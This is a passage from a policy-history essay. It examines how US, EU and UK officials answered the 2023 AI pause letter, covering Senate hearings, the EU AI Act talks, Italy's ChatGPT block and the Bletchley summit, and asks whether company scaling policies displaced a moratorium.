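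Altman said the letter's framing was wrong. OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, and did not plan to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. He was not sure what anyone would do when a six-month pause ended. He wanted audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model must pass before training, rather than "a calendar-clock pause", and wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for GPT-4. He expected that OpenAI would at some point have to stop because it had found something it did not understand, but said this had not happened yet.

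On this account, the letter's minimum pause would hardly have changed OpenAI's plans for its next model, but Altman still opposed it. His alternative already contained the central idea of a scaling policy, which is to keep developing, test for danger, and stop if the results warrant it.

Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley, the senator most sympathetic to the idea, asked whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards. When she repeated her doubt, he dropped the matter and proposed instead that Congress let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

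Blumenthal then said, "The world won't wait." He said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign" because scientists elsewhere would not pause and adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was more categorical: "There will be no pause." He said there was no enforcement body and nobody was pausing. Marcus agreed that a pause was not realistic, and said he had signed the letter to call attention to the problems and to shift effort towards trustworthy AI.

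Marcus, the only signatory in the room, thus stopped supporting the demand within minutes of its being raised. He was an unusual signatory, more worried about unreliable chatbots than about superhuman machines, and a campaigner who wanted the halt for its own sake would have argued harder. But such a campaigner would still have had to answer the senators' reasons for dismissing it. Neither Blumenthal nor Booker said that OpenAI's own standards made a pause unnecessary.

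### What legislators wanted instead

Licensing drew far more enthusiasm at the hearing. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this to requiring a permit to build a nuclear power plant. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress "absolutely" had to create an agency. But Montgomery did not want a new regulator, and Mazie Hirono of Hawaii struggled to imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology. Hawley warned that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, though he allowed that this one might be different.

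In June Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, set out his own plan, the SAFE Innovation framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability, but Schumer called innovation the "north star". That year the plan led mainly to a series of closed forums where senators heard from executives, researchers and campaigners. Rounds, who had rejected the pause on the day it made headlines, was one of the four senators who ran the forums.

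Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July. Its witnesses were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two computer scientists who had signed the pause letter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Bengio warned that human-level AI might be only years away, and Russell warned that nobody had solved the problem of controlling machines more powerful than people. Hawley then asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell asked for a regulatory agency and a rule removing dangerous systems from the market. Bengio wanted investment in safety on the same scale as investment in capabilities. Amodei wanted compulsory testing and auditing.

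Neither signatory raised the pause in more than two hours of testimony. They may have thought that asking for it would waste a rare opportunity, which would suggest they expected little interest. The letter had also asked for a dedicated regulator, audits and safety research, so they were still pursuing much of its programme. But senators could not feel much pressure for a moratorium when two of its most distinguished supporters testified and asked for something else.

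Blumenthal brought up the pause that afternoon, again to dismiss it. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, because the industry was in the middle of a "gold rush". He did pay attention to the public unease that pollsters were finding that year, and the word he kept hearing about AI, in Connecticut and around the country, was "scary". He took this as a reason to regulate development, but never to stop it.

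Early in September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would require companies doing high-risk AI development to obtain a licence, create an independent body to oversee them, make them liable for harm, and impose rules on transparency and national security. At a third hearing on 12 September, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported the plan and agreed that developers of the most advanced models should need a government licence before going ahead.

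The licensing framework came closest to a pause of anything Congress discussed in 2023, because an authority that can refuse a licence can stop a company until its safeguards are adequate. But the framework would have let companies that met its conditions continue, whereas the letter asked all of them to stop first.

Licensing had opponents too. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the same hearing that senators were "not nearly ready" to write a sensible bill and would more likely take "baby steps". Under his own bill, consumers would have been told when a machine had generated what they were seeing, and who owned it. Where the letter had asked AI labs to pause, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, wanted Congress to "pause before we regulate".

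No federal bill in 2023 or 2024 appears to have proposed halting the training of AI models. The senators at these hearings mentioned many bills, on liability, election advertising, labelling, privacy and a digital regulator, but none for a moratorium. A representative with no allies could have introduced one unnoticed, and only a check of every bill from those two years would rule that out. Such a bill would have put the demand for a pause on the third step of the traction scale, but would not have shown that Congress was interested.

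### The White House commitments

The period before responsible scaling policies is an imperfect test of whether governments would have taken up a pause without them, because companies made other promises during it. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the models from theft, and let third parties report weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September.

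Where the commitments referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The pause letter had called for companies to temporarily stop training such models. The commitments were therefore based on the assumption that companies would train them, and set rules for how they would do so.

The White House commitments also divide the window in two. For the first 121 days, there were neither scaling policies nor White House commitments, although companies did describe their own safety practices, as Altman had in May. For the remaining 60 days, only scaling policies were missing. The whole window is therefore evidence about the narrow counterfactual, in which other voluntary commitments remain in place, but only the first four months come close to the broad one, in which companies promise nothing. The boundary between the two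 periods is not sharp, since the White House must have been negotiating the commitments for some time before it announced them.

If the commitments relieved pressure on officials, their attitudes should have changed after 21 July. Blumenthal's are the easiest to track because he spoke at length both before and after that date. Four days after the announcement, he praised the president for acting, then called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and "only a start". Later that afternoon, he used safety testing as an example of why voluntary promises were insufficient. He said Anthropic had spent months testing its model for biological dangers with leading biosecurity experts, while another company, as he understood it, had used graduate students.

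He also found the promises encouraging because he thought they showed that security testing and transparency were achievable and would not stifle innovation. His remarks are an example of the stepping-stone effect, since he was a legislator using what companies had agreed to do as evidence that a law could require it. Seven weeks later he was promoting a licensing regime. Amodei had told the July hearing that "private action is not enough", eight weeks before his company published the first scaling policy.

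Blumenthal was only one senator, and probably among the hardest to reassure. The commitments may have had more influence inside the administration, which had chosen to spend the early summer collecting them. But the administration had shown no interest in a pause in March either, before it had any commitments to point to. The commitments were also written to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

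### The executive order

Part of that regulation came on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI, 101 days after the first commitments and 41 days after Anthropic's scaling policy. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training unusually powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence.

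The threshold was 10²⁶ computational operations in training, several times more than outside estimates of the number used to train GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³. Companies training models above the threshold had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

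The order did not require anyone to get permission, pass a test or stop. A company whose tests revealed a serious danger had to tell the government, but the order gave the government no new power to halt the training. A president probably could not have imposed a general halt without a new law, so a pause would likely have needed the consent of Congress.

The government's use of a computing-power threshold shows how far official action fell short of the letter. In March, the Future of Life Institute suggested that computing power could determine which training runs should stop. In May, Altman told senators that it would be the easiest way to decide which systems needed a licence. By October, the government had adopted it, but only to decide which companies had to report.

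The order is mixed evidence for the preemption charge. Voluntary promises did not prevent binding rules, and the order made some of the companies' July promises compulsory, including sharing test results with the government. But the administration adopted a much weaker rule than licensing when Anthropic's policy was public and its competitors were preparing their own. The order's timing does not show that these policies weakened it. The White House had announced in July, before any scaling policy existed, that it was preparing an order, and had never suggested that the order would contain a moratorium.

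### The reasons officials gave

Six of the officials who opposed a pause or dismissed it as unrealistic during the window gave reasons in public.

| Official | When | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mike Rounds | March 2023 | China would not stop; nobody could enforce a pause abroad |
| Representative Jay Obernolte | March 2023 | Adversaries and unscrupulous actors would not stop; AI's benefits outweigh its costs |
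| General Paul Nakasone | Spring 2023 | The narrow lead over China would fray |
| John Sherman, Pentagon | May 2023 | Adversaries would not stop; a global halt is virtually impossible |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | May and July 2023 | Adversaries and foreign scientists would not stop; companies are in a "gold rush" |
| Senator Cory Booker | May 2023 | Nobody could enforce a pause, and nobody was pausing |

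Five of the six cited foreign rivals, and three doubted that anyone could carry out or enforce a pause. None cited company commitments.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Every statement except Blumenthal's in July came before the White House commitments, so most of these officials could not have cited them. They could have cited the safety work that companies were already doing, but did not. The tally is mainly useful for showing which other reasons were sufficient. An official who refused a pause because China would not join would still have refused if no company had ever made a promise.

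Blumenthal's July statement is the only good evidence on whether a commitment affected the response to the pause call. He discussed the new promises and the pause at the same hearing, saying that the promises were inadequate and that a pause would not happen because there was too much money to be made. He did not say that the promises made a pause unnecessary, though he had the chance.

Six people are a small sample, limited to those who happened to talk to reporters, speak at defence events or sit on one subcommittee. Their stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Senators warmed to the executives. Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting him privately and told Altman he believed Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the dangers, and Booker said he believed in Altman's values. This trust could have made a pause seem less urgent without anyone saying so, but it came from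 personal contact and public testimony, months before OpenAI had a scaling policy.

### Whether six months was long enough

Critics can reply that the test was too short. Movements take years to build, and Congress is slow even when it agrees. Dick Durbin, the chair of the Judiciary Committee, told the May hearing that the committee had taken almost two decades to turn to protecting children on social media, and that the Senate existed to "slow things down". By this standard, the lack of a moratorium bill after 181 days is weak evidence of what Congress might have done after three or four years of growing pressure. Members of Congress did propose pauses later, when scaling policies were already in force.

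The reply is right about adoption but weaker about endorsing a proposal or introducing a bill, which a single legislator can do within weeks. Senators did so for ideas they liked. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill on AI companies' liability by July and published a licensing framework by early September, less than four months after their first hearing. Legislators also had time to propose a moratorium, but they did not want to.

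If the pause movement had only needed more time, it should have been gaining support, even if slowly. Public support held steady over the summer, but the movement's high point in Congress was Mast's remark in the first week of publicity. By mid-May a signatory had told senators that a pause was unrealistic, and by late July two others were asking for different things. The pause was losing ground even though interest in AI law grew quickly over the same months.

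A second reply is that voluntary standards had already begun to take the place of a pause. When Hawley asked about a pause, Altman answered with standards his own company had developed. Companies later put the same answer in writing in their scaling policies, with thresholds and a promise. On this view, voluntary restraint was on offer from the start and may already have contributed to the senators' lack of interest in a pause. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at the September hearing, described the general danger when he said that half measures risk "giving us the illusion that we've done enough".

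Altman's testimony does show that the argument for conditional stopping was already circulating in May 2023. But at the same hearing he also asked for a licensing agency, required safety tests and independent audits, so he was largely proposing legislation in place of a pause. Hawley did not seem reassured and pressed him on whether he was really comfortable with the existing technology. And if companies could make the argument so effectively in May, they could still have made it without the scaling policies that began in September. Altman's reply therefore weakens the case against scaling policies in particular, although it supports the case against voluntary restraint in general.

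If scaling policies preempted any stricter law, it was more plausibly licensing than a moratorium. A week before Anthropic published its policy, the subcommittee's chair, its senior Republican and Microsoft all backed licensing, yet Congress never enacted it. That sequence is consistent with preemption, but senators were already predicting failure for other reasons. In July Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had warned that without quick action Congress could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". Hawley complained at the same hearing that in his time in the Senate there had been much talk about the big technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on meaningful legislation.

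## How European lawmakers answered: the AI Act and Italy's ChatGPT block

The European Union could have acted on the pause letter more easily than the United States, because its legislators were already writing a law on AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament was still drafting its own version when the letter appeared. Any member could have proposed a moratorium as an amendment, but nobody appears to have done so. Instead, twelve of the members in charge of the bill answered the letter by promising regulation, five months before Anthropic published the first scaling policy.

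### Twelve members answer the letter

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by their use and contained little on foundation models, large models such as GPT-4 that people can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, set out to fill this gap on 14 March 2023. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) reported that they wanted outside auditors to check such models for performance, predictability and safety, and developers to document any risks they could not remove. The pause letter came eight days later, so it did not start the push for regulation.

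By 14 April the plan had become a draft article, 28b, in the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023). Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks "prior and throughout development", involve independent experts, and register their models. The draft also covered "large training runs", the subject of the pause letter. A new European AI Office would decide how much computing power counted as large, keep a record of known runs, and report on them every year, but the draft gave it no power to stop them.

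Three days later, Tudorache, Benifei and ten other members of the European Parliament published *A call to action on very powerful AI*. All twelve worked on the AI Act, and they came from five political groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. They wrote that they had taken note of the proposed six-month moratorium and shared some of the concerns behind it, but disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements". They endorsed what they called the letter's core message, "the need for significant political attention".

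This paraphrase generously replaced the demand for a halt with a point that hardly any politician would dispute. The twelve then proposed to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a global summit, though Britain ended up hosting one that November. They also urged companies to make their models safer and more transparent, and invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint. None of these proposals required anyone to stop training. Tudorache told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist", but also "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue".

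The demand for a pause had reached only the first step on the traction scale, where officials notice it. Unlike the American officials, the twelve lawmakers did not cite China or the difficulty of enforcement. They used the letter to strengthen the case for their own bill.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, told Reuters that he was "delighted" with the legislators' reply, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. He said that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". Tegmark may have been welcoming what he could get while hoping for more later, but he gave the legislators no reason to think that they had fallen short. Political attention in Europe moved from a pause to regulation within 26 days, with the approval of the campaign's leader and without any new promise from a company.

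### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy did stop a leading AI product that spring. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after the press reported the leak. On 30 March, the Garante's president signed an emergency order against OpenAI.

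The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings: OpenAI did not properly inform people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check whether users were old enough for the service. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR allows a national authority to restrict or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante used it to suspend OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy through ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

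The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month. The company had to:

- explain publicly how it used personal data in training, and show that explanation to users before they signed up;
- let people object to this use of their data, and have false information about them corrected or erased;
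- ask users their age;
- find a new legal basis for training on users' data, which could be either their consent or its own "legitimate interest".

Two further conditions, an age-verification plan and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, so it did not need users' consent to train on their data, although they could opt out. ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, 29 days after the order.

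The episode weakens the argument, common among American officials, that nobody could enforce a pause. It suggests that a government that controls access to a large market can make a foreign AI company act quickly. A single regulator got a leading AI company to withdraw its best-known product from a country of almost 60 million people. The regulator acted ten days after the leak and needed no new law.

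But blocking a product is much easier than stopping the training of new models. The order covered only data about people in Italy, and OpenAI could keep training models in the United States on other data. The finding about training data could have led to something more drastic, because internet text is full of personal information and removing all of the information about Italians would be very difficult. If the authority had ruled out every legal basis for using such data, it might have made large models almost impossible to train lawfully. Instead, the authority told OpenAI which legal bases the company could use for its users' data, and the training continued.

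The Garante also did not present its order as an answer to the pause letter, which had appeared eight days earlier. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), its final decision in the case, traces the investigation to the leak. The decision also describes how the authority spent much of the rest of 2023 corresponding with OpenAI about age checks and an information campaign that it found disappointing. TNW reported that France and Spain had also opened investigations into ChatGPT by mid-April, again over data privacy. The Italian case is good evidence that European states had the power to intervene, but not that any of them wanted a moratorium.

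### What Parliament chose to ban

During the spring, some members of the parliamentary committee handling the bill proposed banning developers from training generative models on any copyrighted material, according to *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. The committee settled for requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted material they had used. The proposed ban was the closest the negotiations over the Act came to a training moratorium. It could have slowed AI development considerably, since so much published text is under copyright, but it would have applied to weak models as well as powerful ones.

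Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) describes Article 28b as a new provision with legal requirements for developers of foundation models. In Finyear's *EU lawmakers vote for tougher AI rules*, Benifei said that while big technology companies were sounding the alarm over their own creations, Europe had "gone ahead and proposed a concrete response".

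Members of the European Parliament were willing to ban some uses of AI. The text they adopted would have outlawed AI for social scoring, for predicting crimes from people's profiles, for inferring emotions at work or school, and for identifying people in public places in real time. The bans covered marketing, deploying or using a system, but not training one. Parliament could amend the list of banned practices for nearly three months after the pause letter, and it lengthened the list considerably, but it did not add the training of very powerful models. The first scaling policy cannot explain this omission, because it came three months after Parliament adopted the text.

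### Codes of conduct in place of law

Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. By the autumn, Spain, as the Council's chair, had steered the talks towards a tiered system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The talks broke down on 9 November. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), delegates at a Council working group meeting opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm attributed the reversal to Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from national AI companies. It named two that feared excessive regulation, Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France.

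On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a counter-proposal, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and that Europe needed room for its own companies in the "global race of AI". They rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's size, intended uses, limitations, and results in tests for bias and security, and a governance body could check the cards. The EU would impose no penalties at first, but might introduce some later if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem.

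In this case, the three countries did propose self-regulation as a substitute for law. They hold nearly half of the EU's population, and under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the Act. Their proposal is the best evidence in Europe for the critics' general fear that voluntary standards can endanger binding ones.

It is much weaker evidence against scaling policies. The three governments based their codes on principles from the Hiroshima process, a set of talks among the G7 governments. A model card describes an existing model and, unlike a scaling policy, sets no danger threshold and includes no promise to stop. The governments did not mention any company's policy, even though Anthropic's had been public for two months and would have been a convenient example of corporate restraint.

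Their motives were also unrelated to it. They wanted to spare European developers from regulation, and would have wanted this even if Anthropic had published nothing. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* gives another commercial reason. An earlier plan would have bound only the major providers, most of them American, and the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European companies less. Critics can still argue that the Hiroshima principles made self-regulation look respectable. That would be a criticism of voluntary standards in general, and governments had sponsored these ones.

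Opponents replied quickly. Open Future, a think tank, called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) called the proposal "regulation-washing" and quoted AI experts who had warned the German government that people would regard an Act that left out foundation models as a "historic failure". Hacker (2023), a law professor, argued for binding rules on economic grounds. Correcting a fault once in a foundation model is cheaper than correcting it in a thousand products built on it, and a study of models somewhat less advanced than GPT-4 had put the cost of compliance at roughly 1% of development costs.

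### How the binding rules survived

The Commission sought a compromise that kept the tiers but reduced the duties. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, the Spanish presidency assured governments that the compromise contained "only very limited obligations". Eight days later, the negotiators had a tougher draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

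| | Three governments, 18 November | Spanish presidency, 28 November | Negotiating draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stricter rules | None; one regime for all models | 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10,000 business users in the EU | 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Main duties for the most powerful models | Publish a model card | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft and attack | The same, plus adversarial testing and energy reporting |
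| How developers show compliance | By following a code of conduct | Through an approved code of practice, or other means such as "self- or co-regulatory instruments" | Through a code of practice, or other means that the Commission approves |

Outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4 fall between the two thresholds, so the lower one would have covered the best-known powerful model of the time, which the higher one would probably have missed. The wording on compliance also became stricter. Under the November draft, a developer might have offered its own scaling policy as a "self-regulatory instrument", but the December draft no longer mentioned such instruments.

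Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models on 7 December, after a 22-hour session, and the rest of the Act late the next day. The three governments had wanted codes to replace the rules, but according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the agreed codes would complement them. The deal also included the penalties that the three had hoped to postpone. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) put the fine for breaching the Act's obligations at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

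The binding rules probably survived mainly because Parliament had a veto and was prepared to use it. Its members had already voted for rules on foundation models and insisted on keeping them in the text. "Today, the foundation models are part of the text," Benifei said three days before the joint proposal came out, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Governments also risked losing the whole Act if talks dragged on, because Spain's Council presidency ended in December and a European election was due in June. Even France, Germany and Italy wanted some version of the Act, and the compromise gave them part of what they had asked for. Most models would face only light duties, and developers could use codes to show compliance.

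Self-regulation weakened the law but did not preempt it. Parliament had wanted to require risk reduction, testing and outside experts for every foundation model, but the deal reserved the heavier duties for a few of the largest. This fits the more modest version of the preemption charge, which is about losing stricter law, and three governments and their national companies were responsible for it. The November and December drafts do not cite any company's scaling policy. The December draft lists several of the dangers such policies address, including help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but it credits "international approaches" with identifying them.

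No EU institution or national government appears to have proposed a moratorium on training at any stage. The November draft's definition of a general-purpose model even excluded all "research, development, and prototyping activities preceding the release on the market". The final talks were private, so somebody may have raised the idea without leaving a record. But a serious proposal would have had to appear in a draft or an amendment, and European journalists were reporting on leaked drafts throughout.

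### Company frameworks under the code of practice

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. By then the AI Office had overseen the writing of a code of practice that details how developers can meet them. AI companies took part in the drafting, and some of the legislators who had defeated the codes of conduct in 2023 suspected they were losing the same argument again. In March 2025 a group including Benifei wrote to the Commission to express their "grave concern". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they believed the draft overturned what the legislators had intended.

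The final code, published in July 2025, gave company safety frameworks a formal place in European regulation. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and give it to the AI Office. They also agree to keep developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. These commitments are essentially a scaling policy, including the conditional pause. The companies still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can question their judgement and, since August 2026, fine them for breaching the Act. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the law.

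The code is a clear example of the stepping-stone effect. The claim by Anthropic's staff that company frameworks were a foundation for the AI Act is truer of the code than of the Act, since negotiators had settled the Act's main duties before most of the frameworks existed. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, undertaking not to proceed with a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. That undertaking still applied in Europe when the company removed the pause commitment from its own policy in February 2026.

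## The United Kingdom and the Bletchley summit

If scaling policies displaced a pause anywhere, it was most likely in Britain. Within about six weeks of Anthropic's first scaling policy, the British government had given the idea an official name, asked leading companies to publish safety policies that covered it, and held a session on it at the first AI Safety Summit. During those weeks, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak publicly rejected a moratorium. But his reasons did not depend on anything the companies had promised, and his government had chosen its general approach to AI before any company published a scaling policy.

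### The government's position before September

In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, the government published a White Paper on AI regulation in which it called its approach "pro-innovation" and left the technology to existing regulators. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, later conceded to a parliamentary committee that the White Paper's tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", but denied that its content had.

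The emphasis changed over the summer. The government put £100 million into a taskforce on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Time).

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, had argued before his appointment that stopping the race towards "godlike AI" was a crucial priority. His appointment is the best sign that the British government might have become open to limits on development, but his job was to build a team that could test models. When he arrived, his department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By the summit, the taskforce's researchers had 150 years of combined experience.

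On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit, none of which concerned limits on development. Officials wanted countries to agree on the risks of frontier AI, set up a process for working together, discuss what safety measures individual organisations should take, find areas for joint safety research, and show how AI could do good. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later repeated these objectives.

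Anthropic published its policy fifteen days later. Officials may already have heard of the idea, but they had planned a summit on testing, research and companies' own precautions before any published scaling policy could reassure them.

### Why Sunak rejected a moratorium

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, six days before the summit, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He quoted the statement about the risk of extinction from AI that hundreds of experts had signed earlier that year. But he said that nobody needed to lose sleep over that risk yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

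His answer to these dangers was "not to rush to regulate". He called this "a point of principle", saying that Britain believed in innovation and that its presumption would always be to encourage it. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. According to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, he gave much the same reasons when asked about regulation that morning.

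Milmo (2023), in the next day's Guardian article *The risks Sunak sets up safety body*, reported that the prime minister would not support a moratorium on advanced AI development. Sunak said a moratorium was not "practical or enforceable" and again cited the principle of encouraging innovation.

A reliable way for governments to monitor training could in theory have weakened the objection about enforcement. The appeal to innovation would have remained, and it did not depend on what companies did. Sunak also did not present the companies' policies as an adequate safeguard. He complained in the speech that only the organisations developing AI were testing it for safety, and said that the country "should not rely on them marking their own homework".

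Sunak said that instead of regulating, the government was building its own capacity to evaluate models and would turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. If anything reassured him that Britain could do without binding rules for the time being, it was this institute, which grew out of a taskforce that predated every scaling policy.

Sunak's statement is weaker evidence than the American refusals of the spring because he spoke 37 days after Anthropic published its policy, when his government was already promoting such policies. Anthropic's policy could have influenced him without his mentioning it. However, American officials had called a pause unenforceable months before any scaling policies existed, and Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation had been his government's policy since March.

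### What the government asked of companies

In September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Their answers came out on 27 October, the day after Sunak's speech. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), released with them, described what good policies might contain.

The guide covered nine areas, six of which came from the White House commitments of July. The government added two more, on preventing misuse and on checking training data. The remaining area, which it placed first, was "responsible capability scaling", its own name for the approach in Anthropic's policy. The government did not intend the order to show importance, but its press release gave scaling more space than any other area.

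The guide broke responsible capability scaling down into seven practices:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing or deploying it, and keep monitoring them.
2. Set thresholds in advance for how much risk is acceptable.
3. Commit to specific safeguards at each threshold.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage, from training to public release.
5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are in place.
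6. Share risk assessments with governments and other AI companies.
7. Make named people accountable, and let outsiders verify compliance.

Some of this was demanding. Thresholds were supposed to be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Companies were to add a safety margin so that safeguards would apply before a model became dangerous. As part of preparing to pause, they were also to warn customers that they might lose access.

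The guide's advice on sharing information also suggested that companies describe a planned model to the government before training it and explain why the training would not pose an unacceptable risk. This would have resembled a licence application, except that the government did not claim the power to refuse it.

The whole guide was optional. The government wrote that it was not "government policy that must be enacted", that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied to them, and that some practices might be infeasible or undesirable. The day after the prime minister rejected a moratorium, his government advised companies to prepare for pauses of their own.

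The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named six companies that had answered a government questionnaire: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A companion page, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), added Inflection. Most of these companies did not yet have a full scaling policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit*, judged Anthropic's answers the best and OpenAI's clearly second. He called the publication of the policies "an excellent development", because outsiders could now press companies to improve them or governments to make them binding.

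The best evidence that scaling policies occupied the political agenda comes from the UK. In a few weeks the idea went from one company's website to the first item in a British government guide. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023), published on 16 October, devoted one of the first day's eight roundtable discussions to what developers should do "to scale responsibly". After the summit, in a statement to Parliament on 9 November, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government claimed credit for encouraging leading companies to publish scaling policies.

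Hogarth is the nearest British example of the relief that the preemption charge describes. He had wanted to stop the race, and now he welcomed the companies' documents on behalf of the government. But he called their transparency only "a first step towards providing assurance", and he was speaking in a press release for his employer, which had ruled out a moratorium the day before. It is impossible to tell from this whether he had changed his mind.

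The government itself had also asked for the documents. Like the White House in July, it had already decided not to impose requirements for the time being. The policies did not cause that decision, though they may have made the government more comfortable with it.

### Control AI's campaign

Control AI set out to stop the summit from endorsing scaling policies. Other campaigning was also under way in London. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* described a small set of billboards asking for a pause on scaling, and acknowledged that Control AI was doing "bigger campaigning", including its YouGov poll.

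Control AI claims to have put AI on the front pages in Britain and to have reversed an endorsement of scaling policies, "with even the UK Prime Minister refusing to use the term when expressly asked". It also claims to have kept any endorsement of them out of the summit's communiqué, and lists as an achievement a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk.

The claim about the communiqué accurately describes its text. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not mention scaling policies by either their original name or the British one. The closest passage encourages "all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. That description covers scaling policies but also many weaker documents, and the passage does not mention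 stopping.

It is less certain that Control AI caused the omission. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg report, quoted passages from a draft dated 16 October. Those passages already included an almost identical sentence about companies' plans and did not endorse scaling policies. An endorsement may have appeared elsewhere in the draft or in an earlier version, but Control AI does not give the wording it opposed or say when that wording was removed.

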